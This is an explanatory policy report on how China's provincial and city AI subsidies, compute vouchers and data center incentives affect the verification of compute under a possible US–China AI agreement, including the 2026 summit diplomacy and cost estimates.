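# China's provincial AI industrial policy and the verification of computing power

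## What compute verification is and why the location of chips matters to it

In compute verification, one party to an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) checks how much computing power another party has and what it does with that power. Compute is the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models. As of December 2026, no agreement limits compute, so work on verification consists of proposals, laboratory pilots and comparisons with arms control. Most of the proposals focus mainly on the United States and China.

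In China, cities and provinces subsidize computing, recruit data center operators and set up AI zones, often in competition with one another. Hundreds of local governments help build the country's compute, which could make an AI agreement harder to verify. Chips look harder to count across several hundred data halls than across twenty, and the central government itself may not know the total. But an agreement that covers only very large clusters could exempt most of those halls, and a small hall may be of little use to a state that wants to cheat. Whether local governments' involvement matters to an agreement depends on how many chips it takes to do something the agreement would forbid, and on where those chips can be located.

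### Chips, clusters and data centers

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic that AI models use, mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, is the usual reference point, and Huawei's Ascend 910C is a Chinese counterpart. Eight H100s typically share one server, which weighs about 130 kilograms and fits in a van. A cluster is a group of servers connected by a network fast enough for their chips to work on a single calculation. A data center is the building or campus that supplies clusters with power and cooling, and it may hold several clusters with different owners.

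The size of a calculation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as the multiplication of two decimal numbers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training the most powerful systems of that year took about 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. If 10,000 of them ran at a third of that peak, a 10²⁵ FLOP run would take 10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × ⅓), or 3 million seconds, which is about five weeks. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, estimates that training compute has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. At that pace, the largest runs of late 2026 would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

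Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an H100 in the same number format. The Ascend 910C reaches roughly 0.8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits, so one chip is about 0.8 H100e and a cluster of 10,000 is about 8,000 H100e. The unit ignores memory and networking, so it can overstate what a cluster achieves. Chinese officials usually quote capacity in EFLOPS, or 10¹⁸ operations a second. One EFLOPS at 16 bits is about 1,000 H100e, but the same hardware has a higher EFLOPS figure in a format with fewer bits, and announcements often leave the format out.

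### The two claims a verifier must check

An agreement on compute would depend on each state's claims that it had declared every relevant chip and was using those chips as promised, for instance to run existing models but not to train new ones above a limit. Which chips are relevant would depend on the threshold, the size above which the rules apply.

A state could be honest about the second claim and still cheat on the first. Suppose it holds a million H100e, declares 95 percent of them and opens those sites to any inspector. The other 50,000, running at a third of peak, could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about ten weeks if they were in one place or could work together at a distance. A 5 percent error in the inventory would then be enough to defeat the agreement. The same error would hardly matter if the total were much lower or the forbidden level much higher.

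Much of the current engineering concerns the second claim. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* gives examples of what Amodo's tools might one day prove, such as that a given set of chips is only running models and not training them, that the model on those chips has passed certain tests, or that training follows agreed code and data. Amodo is a hardware firm that builds such tools, so its optimism deserves some skepticism. Its examples also assume that the verifier already knows which chips to test and where they are.

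Location matters for checking both claims. For the first, an inspector compares the declared addresses with evidence of other sites from satellites, trade records and informants. For the second, the inspector has to visit the hardware or attach instruments to it. The UN board considers compute promising to verify, partly because large-scale AI work needs physical hardware, often in big clusters, which outsiders can monitor more easily than data or algorithms. This argument becomes weaker as clusters get smaller.

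The board also describes compute as "concentrated", meaning that few companies can develop the leading models and that one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. Spreading data centers across a country does not affect that kind of concentration, but a shift to chips made in Chinese factories reduces it. The two trends are easy to confuse because both are happening in China at the same time.

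States may not want to disclose where their chips are. The board warns that basic facts such as location or capacity can leak strategically sensitive information, and a full register of AI sites would also give a rival a list of targets. Knowing where a chip is also does not establish who uses it. The board notes that developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction, which would get round any check that depends on tracing shipments or locating chips. A complete map of the chips inside China would miss whatever Chinese companies rent in, say, Malaysia.

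### An early catalogue of methods

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues drew up one of the first lists of ways to check such claims. They offered it as an unsystematic first step, based on published work and informal interviews. They assume an opponent who is actively hiding something, and they look for unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs. These two violations correspond only roughly to the two claims above, since a declared data center can still break the rules by exceeding its permitted size. Their ten methods fall into three categories, according to whose cooperation each requires.

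National technical means need no permission from the suspected state. Wasil and colleagues count five of them:

- remote sensing, in which satellites look for cooling equipment and for the heat that chips give off;
- whistleblowers;
- energy monitoring, which converts a site's power use into an estimate of its FLOP;
- customs data, which can expose a surge of chip imports that declared sites do not explain;
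- financial intelligence on large purchases.

They also suggest a way to cheat each method. A state could pump waste heat into a lake, put a data center inside a power plant, or make its own chips, which would not appear in customs records. China's industrial policy already promotes domestic chipmaking, whatever the motive. They add that energy readings may catch only large violations, and that national technical means in general have difficulty "when compute is distributed across multiple smaller sites". They do not develop this point or say how small or how numerous the sites would have to be.

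Access-dependent methods are inspections that the inspected state has to agree to. Inspectors could visit chip factories, AI developers and data centers. At data centers, they would check serial numbers against the declared inventory, add up the chips' total speed and look for tampering. Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty, which allowed each side 18 inspections a year. They concede that a visit to a data center would probably reveal forbidden training only if the chips logged their activity, so inspection partly depends on hardware that does not yet exist at scale.

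The third category covers that hardware. A chip could report its own location, or it could send an alert when someone connects it to more chips than the rules allow. The nearest precedent Wasil and colleagues found for automatic reporting is a line of Nvidia graphics cards that detected cryptocurrency mining and slowed down. This precedent is discouraging, because miners had software that defeated the limiter by 2022. Hardware methods also don't work on chips already in use, which lack the features. The parties to an agreement would have to retrofit those chips or wait for them to wear out.

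These ideas have advanced only a little since 2024. Amodo has a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips that aims to check a computation by running it again, and the startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to break the mechanisms. The experts the UN board cites disagree widely about checks inside the chip itself. The most hopeful expect production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

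### Who governs a Chinese data center

An agreement would bind the Chinese state as a single signatory, but four levels of government matter to a data center. Below the central government in Beijing are 31 provincial-level governments on the mainland: 22 provinces, five autonomous regions such as Inner Mongolia, and four cities, including Shanghai, that rank as provinces. The next level has roughly 330 units, most of them cities that include large areas of countryside. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with a large data center industry, covers more area than Switzerland. Below these are about 2,800 counties and urban districts. The Communist Party committee at each level largely decides the careers of officials one level down, so Beijing has considerable influence over local leaders' goals, though it knows less about what they do.

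A developer normally registers a data center with the county, city or provincial planning office, called the development and reform commission. For large projects, a higher office, usually the province's, reviews the energy use. The money comes mainly from telecom operators, cloud companies, and city- and province-owned investment firms, supported by bank loans and local subsidies.

The records for a single site can therefore be spread across several offices, and its chips can be listed as assets of a company that reports to a city government. To make a full declaration, Beijing would have to assemble those records. One way it might do so is through its planned national computing network, which would link and register computing capacity.

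### Where diplomacy stands

The question became less hypothetical in 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times. After the first summit, in Beijing in May, Trump told reporters that they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*, 2026). On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the governments would open a dialogue.

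People disagreed from the start about what the dialogue should aim for. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued that the two sides should trade technical best practices and avoid anything like arms control until they had rebuilt some trust. They were responding to Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wanted agreements that would place some constraints on AI development in both countries. McGuire's approach would require verification almost at once, while a dialogue limited to trading best practices would have nothing to verify.

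Pressure for such tools came from inside the industry. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. The statement's page lists 1,171 signatories, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. A day later, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gave a higher count. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked with the White House about building such tools, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The signatories ask for "technical and governance tools" without naming compute or verification. Amodo and others have interpreted the request as including verification, which is reasonable, since no company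 or country could coordinate its pace with rivals it cannot check.

The second summit, in Washington in late September, produced a China–US AI Dialogue, with its next exchange in November, and a channel for communication about AI incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the two together as one of its eight items. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). As of 17 November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

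Accounts of the third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ somewhat. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not use that phrase, but reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasizes the leaders' differences, reporting Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. The most specific result came from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his statement that the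 leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

None of the published results of the three summits includes a check on compute. Neither government has committed to counting its chips, disclosing where they are or admitting inspectors, and an incident channel relies on what each side chooses to report. The only step in November that concerned the location of chips was unilateral. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese firms rent computing power. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

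## How Chinese cities subsidize the use of AI computing

A compute voucher is a local government subsidy that pays part of a firm's bill for rented AI chips. Chengdu, the capital of Sichuan province, started a pilot in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies*. The central government soon encouraged other places to follow. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* reports that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, endorsed vouchers in its guidance for East Data, West Compute after a meeting in December 2023. That national program adds to the supply of computing power by steering data centers to eight hub regions.

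According to press reports in early 2024, 17 cities were offering computing vouchers, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000 each. Provinces, smaller cities and individual urban districts now run programs too, and Beijing offers up to 30 million yuan (about $4.4 million) to a single applicant. There seems to be no official national count of these programs.

### From the rental bill to the rebate

Most recipients of "computing vouchers" (算力券) rent chips, pay the supplier and then ask the government to refund part of the money, rather than receiving a voucher they can spend. The clearest instructions come from Beijing E-Town, an industrial district in the southeast of the capital. 北京经济技术开发区's *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026), the district's guide for applicants, covers rentals from 1 January to 30 June 2026.

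Organizations operating within E-Town's 225 square kilometers could apply between 31 August and 20 September by uploading the rental contract, tax invoices, bank records, two years of audited accounts and a statement of actual use with the supplier's seal. One office checks that the file is complete, and the district's information technology bureau then reviews the substance with outside experts and an auditor. The bureau publishes the list of approved applicants so that the public can object, then pays 30 percent of the chip rental bill, up to 20 million yuan a year. The firm bears the full cost of storage and networking. A firm that paid its supplier in January waits about eight months for the rebate, which is hard on the start-ups that need it most.

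Some cities have tried to shorten this process. Shanghai's 2026 call for applications lets suppliers file on their customers' behalf through a city platform that matches firms with spare capacity (上海市经济信息化委, 2026). Zhuhai, a city near Macau, proposed in a draft to pay automatically for compute that firms bought through the city's platform (珠海市, 2025). *武汉拟发1亿元“算力券* (钛媒体, June 2026) reported that Wuhan plans to open its vouchers to individual founders as well as companies and universities.

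Beijing, Shanghai and E-Town all exclude rentals from affiliated companies, which stops a firm from claiming a subsidy for paying itself. Under *算力券政策申报说明*, the 2026 application rules from Beijing's economy and information technology bureau (北京市经信局), a customer and provider count as affiliated if they share any ownership, directors or profits. A technology company that trains models on its own chips therefore gets no subsidy.

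Applicants must be local, but the chips they use can often be elsewhere. Neither E-Town's guide nor Shanghai's call specifies where the hardware must be, so a Shanghai firm could apparently claim a subsidy for using servers in Inner Mongolia. Zhuhai's draft was more restrictive because it required firms to buy through the city's platform.

Some cities favor certain chips. In Wenzhou, a manufacturing city in Zhejiang province, 温州市人民政府办公室 (2025), the city government's office, set a subsidy rate of 30 percent for domestic compute and 10 percent for other compute. Beijing excludes hardware that national authorities have called a security risk or advised against using, but does not name products.

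### Rates and caps in seven places

The table below gives the terms from governments' own notices, including three more: 上海市经济信息化委 (2025), which set Shanghai's rates; 厦门市人民政府办公厅 (2025), from the general office of the government of Xiamen, a port city in Fujian province; and 嘉兴市人民政府办公室 (2026), from the government office of Jiaxing, near Shanghai.

| Place and notice | Period | Share of the bill | Cap per applicant | Conditions |
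|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 北京市经信局 | Rentals from September 2025 to March 2026 | 10 to 50% | 300,000 to 30 million yuan | Highest rate for research institutes; all public support together limited to 50% of the cost |
| Beijing E-Town, 北京经济技术开发区 | January to June 2026 | 30% | 20 million yuan a year | Chip rental only |
| Shanghai, 上海市经济信息化委 | Rates from July 2025; new call April 2026 | 30% from the city; up to 100% with district money, for at most a year | None stated | Unaffiliated supplier; the fullest support goes to young, small firms |
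| Wenzhou, 温州市人民政府办公室 | August 2025 to 2027 | 30% domestic, 10% other | 500,000 yuan a year | Urban districts pay |
| Zhuhai, 珠海市 | Draft, March 2025 | 50%, or 60% for firms with a registered model or algorithm | 10 million yuan a year | Purchase through the city's platform |
| Xiamen, 厦门市人民政府办公厅 | April 2025 to March 2026 | 30 to 50%, higher for smaller firms | 2 to 10 million yuan a year, higher for larger firms | Since repealed |
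| Jiaxing, 嘉兴市人民政府办公室 | From May 2026 | None stated | 2 million yuan a year | Part of a package for one-person AI firms |

Chengdu has pledged 100 million yuan in vouchers, according to Tom's Hardware, which also reported programs in Shandong and Henan provinces. Jiangxi, a poorer inland province, has its own rules, which took effect on 6 August 2026. The provincial planning commission (江西省发展改革委) issued them and encourages cities in the province to write their own.

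### What a bill of 1 million yuan costs in Xiamen

Xiamen's subsidies can make it hard to work out what a firm pays for AI computing. In April 2026 the Fujian Provincial People's Government reported on its English-language site that the city and its Siming district would cover up to 60 percent of computing expenses. Companies that spend at least 50,000 yuan a year on public AI computing could also claim a "supplemental" rebate of 10 percent, up to 250,000 yuan. The province does not fund this offer. It has a separate subsidy for purchased compute, and its industry department has invited applications (福建省工业和信息化厅, 2026).

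Taken literally, the two payments add up to 70 percent of the bill. On a bill of 1 million yuan, the firm would recover 600,000 plus 100,000 and pay the remaining 300,000. The cap on the rebate would apply only to bills above 2.5 million yuan.

The city's rules make 400,000 yuan the more likely cost. Under the 2025 terms, a firm with revenue below 100 million yuan could recover at most 50 percent from the voucher. The 10 percent rebate would bring the total to 60 percent, so the advertised maximum probably already includes the rebate. Xiamen also gives an applicant that qualifies for two similar city subsidies only the higher one. If officials applied that rule to the April offer, the firm would receive only the 60 percent and would still pay 400,000 yuan. Assuming it also received the 10 percent rebate, a firm with revenue between 100 million and 1 billion yuan would pay 500,000 yuan, and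 one with higher revenue would pay 600,000 yuan.

Even these rates may be out of date. 厦门市人民政府办公厅 (2026) repealed the 2025 terms from 1 April and promised to encourage the use of compute, without naming a percentage. Siming issued 12 new AI support measures on 9 September, according to 东南网's *AI时代，厦门这样布局* (2026).

### AI zones and districts

China's Ministry of Science and Technology designates whole cities as national AI pilot zones. Beijing was the first in 2019, and by the end of 2021 the ministry had named 17 cities and one county. The title brings prestige and some freedom to experiment with local rules, such as those on sharing public data, but cities pay for most of their pilot zone work themselves. Cities also create their own AI districts, which are smaller and probably matter more to a firm choosing where to locate.

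E-Town, one of these, has its own administration, which writes AI policy, reviews applications and pays out the money. It budgets 100 million yuan a year for compute vouchers and the same amount for model vouchers, which pay part of the cost of using another company's AI model. According to 北京经济技术开发区's *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* (2026), model vouchers cover up to 50 percent of the cost, with a limit of 5 million yuan, for organizations that use a model in fields such as medicine, education or manufacturing. The model must be registered with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Hardware does not qualify, and recipients may not resell the service.

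Siming, in Xiamen, has built its AI district around a computing center that opened in April 2025 as a joint venture of government and companies. In *算力筑底座平台赋动能 厦门思明助力中小企业拥抱普惠AI* (卢 and 韩, 2026), the center's director, Hong Zhoupei, says it chose from the start to compete on service rather than size. Its customers include the developer of a model for shipbuilding and the Chinese arm of the forklift maker Linde, which rents compute for internal software and found outside contractors through the center. Nearby, a lab that the district runs with Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, gives small firms free AI tools and training and has served 717 companies.

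In November the center added a service desk for firms that sell AI services abroad. *聚势词元出海激活数字新能 思明词元出海服务中心揭牌* (卢 and 韩, 2026) reports that staff help with paperwork, check applications before firms submit them and put firms in touch with lawyers who know foreign rules. The center has also set aside part of its capacity for these exporters and keeps it separate from the rest.

Other districts compete by covering housing or rent. The Foreign Policy Research Institute found that Zhuhai offered recent graduates a year of free housing and that Lin-gang, a development area in Shanghai, offered start-ups free premises for up to three years. In Shanghai, the companies that run the city's "AI towns" can also apply for vouchers on behalf of their tenants, and the operator of the city's hub for model developers recommends what percentage of a tenant's rent the city should cover.

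### Why officials compete

The Party committee that decides a local leader's promotion can see new companies, output and data centers more easily than it can see whether a subsidy was worth the money. City governments also watch one another. The 2024 AI industry plan from Xiamen's data bureau (厦门市数据管理局), *厦门市人工智能产业发展规划*, has a chapter that compares the city with Tianjin, Nanjing, Hangzhou and Guangzhou.

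王, 朱 and 陆 (2026) interviewed officials and companies in the Yangtze River Delta, around Shanghai, for *害怕被落下就盲目跟风、需求不大也要上*, an article in the state news agency Xinhua's magazine *Outlook*. Local officials said they knew they should build within their means, but feared missing an opportunity or falling behind neighboring cities. One manufacturing city with little need for compute copied its neighbors' vouchers and then could not give all of them away. Another place built a large computing center, but local demand was less than a third of its capacity.

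Competition between cities does influence where companies locate. A software firm in Jiangsu set up a joint venture in Shanghai because the city offered compute subsidies and found it a partner. The vice-president of a chip-design software company that moved its headquarters from Suzhou to Shanghai instead credited Shanghai's industry and the chance to test products there, and said firms needed opportunities more than compute subsidies. Officials worried about firms that open a branch only to collect subsidies. A planning official in an eastern city pointed out that when a subsidized AI company fails, it leaves few assets for the government to recover.

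Xinhua's criticism suggests that the central authorities are aware of the waste, but it does not prove that Beijing will intervene. The Foreign Policy Research Institute sees a familiar pattern in which Beijing sets a priority and lets local governments compete to meet it, as they did in steel, solar panels and electric vehicles. Those industries ended up with a great deal of capacity, and vouchers may be having the same effect on compute.

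### Whether vouchers add chips

Vouchers seem mostly to change who uses chips and where firms register. The money goes to the firms that rent computing power. The head of one local state-owned company told 王 and colleagues that it ran a computing center largely to help the government attract investment, but that only the users received the subsidy. The company covered its running costs but not the depreciation of its equipment. Such an operator has little reason to buy more chips unless a government tells it to.

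The subsidies are also small compared with the national buildup. Shanghai allocates 1 billion yuan a year in computing power vouchers (GMT8 Press, 2026). Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang, raised its annual total to 250 million in 2024 (杭州市人民政府办公厅, 2024). Zhuhai's draft policy allowed up to 500 million, and Chengdu, E-Town and Wuhan account for about 100 million each. Together that is roughly 2 billion yuan. If all of it were spent covering 30 percent of rental costs, it would support about 6.8 billion yuan of rentals, enough to rent some 56,000 H100 chips for a year at an assumed price of 14 yuan (about $2) per chip per hour.

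Guangming Online's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026) reports, from official figures, that China's AI computing capacity grew 177 percent in the year to June 2026, to 2,185 EFLOPS. If those figures use the 16-bit format, the increase was about 1.4 million H100e. The vouchers in this sum would cover the rent on about 4 percent of that increase. Cities missing from the sum would have to spend many times as much as those included to change the conclusion.

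Vouchers can still add some capacity, because subsidized tenants make a new center easier to justify. The Siming center reported that its first phase, 320 PFLOPS (about 320 H100e at 16 bits), was running at full load in November 2026 while it built another 1,680 PFLOPS of domestic chips. Under its 2025 package, Xiamen also paid data center builders 10 percent of the price of their servers, up to 60 million yuan a project, so the effect of the vouchers is hard to separate from that of the server subsidy.

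The central government has placed limits on computing centers built by local governments and state firms. 王 and colleagues found that some places got around these limits by putting a private company in charge, or by having a state firm buy servers without building a center. In these cases, competition for tenants also produces small clusters that would not otherwise exist and that central planners may find harder to see.

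Local totals can also overstate local computing capacity. The Siming center advertises more than 2,600 PFLOPS, but that figure includes capacity elsewhere that the center is only linked to. If the owners of that capacity also report it, the same chips are counted twice.

Vouchers also don't cover the largest training runs. Beijing's top award of 30 million yuan covers half of a 60 million yuan computing bill. At the same assumed price, with chips running at a third of peak speed, 60 million yuan buys about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. A firm can rent more at its own expense.

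### What recipients report to the city

To get a subsidy, a firm has to give the city information that would be useful to a verifier. Shanghai's 2026 call has the most detailed forms. A firm that applies on its own behalf lists every job it ran on the rented chips, with the chip model, the number of chips, the size of the AI model, the amount of training data, and the start and end times to the second. Each line must match the original computer logs. The firm brings these logs to the review, along with software to search them, so that officials can make spot checks.

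One sample entry on the form describes the third stage of training a model on 128 Nvidia A800 chips for 12.6 days. At a third of peak speed, that comes to roughly 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, far below any threshold now under discussion. An official with the whole list could add up the stages to estimate the model's total. The form also shows the share of rented chips that a firm used, 88 percent in the example, so officials could see a large unexplained gap.

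An outside auditor breaks down the spending by supplier and chip model and checks it against contracts and bank payments. The city's sample audit lists Nvidia's A100 and H100 as ordinary entries alongside Huawei's Ascend 910B, although US export rules bar the sale of both Nvidia chips to China.

Other places ask for less. Beijing asks the supplier to certify the amount of compute and the rental period, and the applicant to describe the project. It also tells applicants to leave out classified material, so secret work is unlikely to appear in the applications. On Xiamen's form, 厦门市人民政府's *算力使用情况说明*, firms report their staff numbers, their revenue and how they used the compute. Jiangxi can inspect recipients and recover money from those that lie, and it disqualifies an application if the supplier provides false evidence.

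In Shanghai, district offices check the files first and pass their opinions to the city commission. The call does not provide for sending the logs to the central government or publishing them. The files cover only firms that chose to apply, and only the chips they rented from unaffiliated suppliers. A company that owns a large cluster could therefore be missing from them, and a firm hiding a training run would not apply for the subsidy.

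The move toward model vouchers will probably make these records even less detailed. Shanghai now also calls the vouchers token vouchers, after the small units of text that suppliers use to measure and bill for a model's work. A firm that claims one reports the supplier, the model and the number of tokens, but not the chips that did the computing. 新华网's *厦门真金白银推动人工智能发展* (2026) describes Xiamen's detailed rules of October 2026, which cover 30 percent of a firm's spending on registered models, up to 2 million yuan a year, and set no subsidy rate for renting chips.

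## How provinces attract data centers

Compute vouchers help firms that rent chips. Subsidies for the companies that build data centers have more influence on where the chips end up, and much of this support follows the national East Data, West Compute program (东数西算).

### The eight hubs

The central government approved the hubs in February 2022. Four cover large urban regions: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, the Greater Bay Area of Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macau, and Chengdu-Chongqing. The other four are Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, which Xinhua's *China empowers green, digital future with mega data project* (2022) called "economically backward". Within the hubs, the government picked ten clusters where data centers should go. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* locates some clusters, such as Zhangjiakou, northwest of Beijing,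 near big cities. Others, such as Qingyang in Gansu and Zhongwei in Ningxia, are much more remote.

The reasoning in 2022 was mostly about energy. About 80 percent of China's compute was in the east and 70 percent of its renewable energy was in the west, according to Irene and Nick's article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) argued that electricity can make up 70 percent of a data center's operating costs and that cooler inland air would reduce the power used for cooling. Work that can wait, such as storage and backups, would move west, while services that need an instant response would stay near their users. Officials hoped that capital and skilled workers would follow.

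Provinces also had vacant data center space to fill. *“东数西算”算力向西火热挺进* (杨 and 何, 2022) quotes Wang Jiandong of the State Information Center, a government research body, as saying that lowering vacancy in central and western data centers was one of the program's original aims. The official hub plan of May 2021 had already warned against a building rush that would leave supply and demand out of balance.

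Some inland governments had started much earlier. China Telecom was building a data center near Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, in 2011, and Guizhou began recruiting data centers in 2013. Irene and Nick call the program "fake" because most of the capacity it promoted went to the outskirts of rich eastern cities. In 2025 Hebei and Guangdong still had more capacity than any inland province. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which tracks more than 1,000 Chinese data centers building by building, finds that the program and demand from the largest technology companies are now moving the industry inland. The two accounts are compatible if the first describes where capacity is and the second describes where new capacity is going.

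### What hub status gives a province

The main benefit of hub status is permission to build at scale. In July 2024, the NDRC and other agencies issued a national plan for greener data centers, under which large new data centers should go first to the hub clusters. The plan set a target for hubs to receive at least 60 percent of all new compute by the end of 2025. The agencies also promised to plan big wind and solar bases together with the hubs, and told local officials to speed up energy reviews for AI centers of national importance. Hubs get better network links too. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) set a goal of connecting clusters directly, with delays of at most 1.5 times the theoretical minimum.

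In return, hub sites face stricter rules. A new hub site may draw at most 1.2 units of power for every unit that reaches its computers, compared with 1.25 for large sites elsewhere, and should get more than 80 percent of its electricity from green sources.

Qingyang used the status to plan a large data center cluster, but results have lagged. In 2022 the city was laying out a park of more than 17,000 mu (about 11 square kilometers) and aimed to add 150,000 standard racks, a unit of 2.5 kilowatts each, by the end of 2023. By May 2026 China Mobile, which has about two-thirds of the cluster's compute, had 27,000 racks there, according to 中国电子报, an electronics industry newspaper. The cluster as a whole is therefore probably still far below its 2023 target. However, China Mobile reports that 85 percent of its racks are in use, which is a good rate for an inland site.

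Some provinces also go beyond their national hub designation or build data centers without one. Ningxia's national cluster is Zhongwei, but the regional government added Yinchuan, its capital. Yinchuan aims to become a "capital of computing" under its 2025 industry plan. Shaanxi has no hub, but it built 22 large data centers and three industrial parks in the hope of becoming one, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*.

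### Half-price power for domestic chips

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments were cutting the electricity bills of some of the largest data centers by up to half. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) links the discount to Beijing's September ban on certain Nvidia chips. Domestic replacements use more electricity, and technology companies complained to regulators, according to The Standard's *China subsidizes power for tech firms to boost domestic AI chip development*. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia responded with the discount, which only sites using domestic chips can claim. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips* reports that the discounted price is about 0.4 yuan (5.6 US cents) per kilowatt-hour and that some sites also get cash worth about a year's running costs.

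These prices are hard to reconcile with other figures. If 0.4 yuan is the price after a 50 percent discount, the full price is 0.8 yuan, which seems high for provinces known for cheap power. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* uses a national industrial average of 6 cents, about the same as the discounted price. Perhaps few sites get the full discount, or the figures treat grid charges differently.

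ChinaTalk's article provides figures for estimating what the discount is worth. It models a 400 MW data center over three years, with its equipment drawing 60 percent of full power on average. The table gives the costs for Nvidia's H200 chips and for Huawei's CloudMatrix, a system that links 384 Ascend 910C chips. The last four rows are calculated from ChinaTalk's figures.

| 400 MW site in China, three years | Huawei CloudMatrix | Nvidia H200 |
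|---|---|---|
| Building | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Computing hardware | $4.2 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Electricity at full price | $350 million | $350 million |
| Usable training speed | 128,000 PFLOPS | 227,000 PFLOPS |
| Electricity as share of total cost | 5% | 2% |
| Value of a 50% discount | $175 million | $175 million |
| Discount as share of total cost | 2.5% | 1% |
| Electricity per PFLOPS at full price | $2,700 | $1,500 |

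For the Huawei site, half-price power is worth about $58 million a year. Chips and construction cost almost 20 times as much as the electricity, so the discount will rarely decide whether a company builds a data center, though it can decide which of two provinces gets the project.

Electricity is a larger share of the cost at the Huawei site because the hardware is cheaper per megawatt. The chips also do less work per unit of power, so an operator needs more electricity for the same result. By ChinaTalk's figures, training on Huawei's system takes almost 1.8 times as much electricity as on the H200. A 50 percent discount cuts Huawei's electricity cost to about $1,370 per PFLOPS, slightly below the H200's at full price. Tom's Hardware reports a smaller gap, with domestic chips using 30 to 50 percent more power than Nvidia's weaker H20. At that gap, a discount of 23 to 33 percent would cancel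 the difference, and a 50 percent discount would make electricity cheaper for the firm with domestic chips.

Other estimates of electricity's share of costs are much higher. Gordon (2026) reports in *China could be the 'big winner' in the AI race* that Baidu's chief financial officer, Henry He, said electricity can be about 35 percent of the cost of inference (running a finished model). He compared prices of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour in Ningxia and Gansu with 25 cents in Beijing or Shanghai. At 25 cents, four times the national average that ChinaTalk uses, electricity would be 18 percent of the Huawei site's cost. The rest of the gap may arise because the estimates count different costs, for instance if Baidu leaves out the building or keeps its chips for longer than three years. The NDRC's figure of 70 percent covers only operating costs, which exclude chips and construction. ChinaTalk estimates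 that electricity makes up about nine-tenths of the combined cost of power, staff and water, so the NDRC's figure can be right and still be a poor guide to where to build a data center.

The discount saves a site money only when its chips run, so a site half as busy as ChinaTalk assumes would save roughly half as much. The discount therefore does less than a construction grant would to encourage data halls that sit empty. To enforce the condition, local officials have to know which chips a site uses, and a verifier would want the same information.

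It is unclear whether Beijing approved of the discounts. In the 2024 plan, it told provinces to scrap the electricity discounts they had created for energy-intensive industries, but did not specify whether those industries include data centers. The domestic-chip condition, however, fits national policy. According to Semafor, the central government has also banned foreign AI chips from new data center projects that receive any state money.

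### Land, taxes and borrowed money

Chinese local governments control the supply of building land, so they can prepare a site before a company has committed to it. Qingyang set land aside for its whole park. China Mobile planned a 90,000-square-meter, 300 MW campus there all at once, then received the land in batches as it built. The Strategist also lists rent reductions, tax breaks and housing support among the incentives provinces offer builders.

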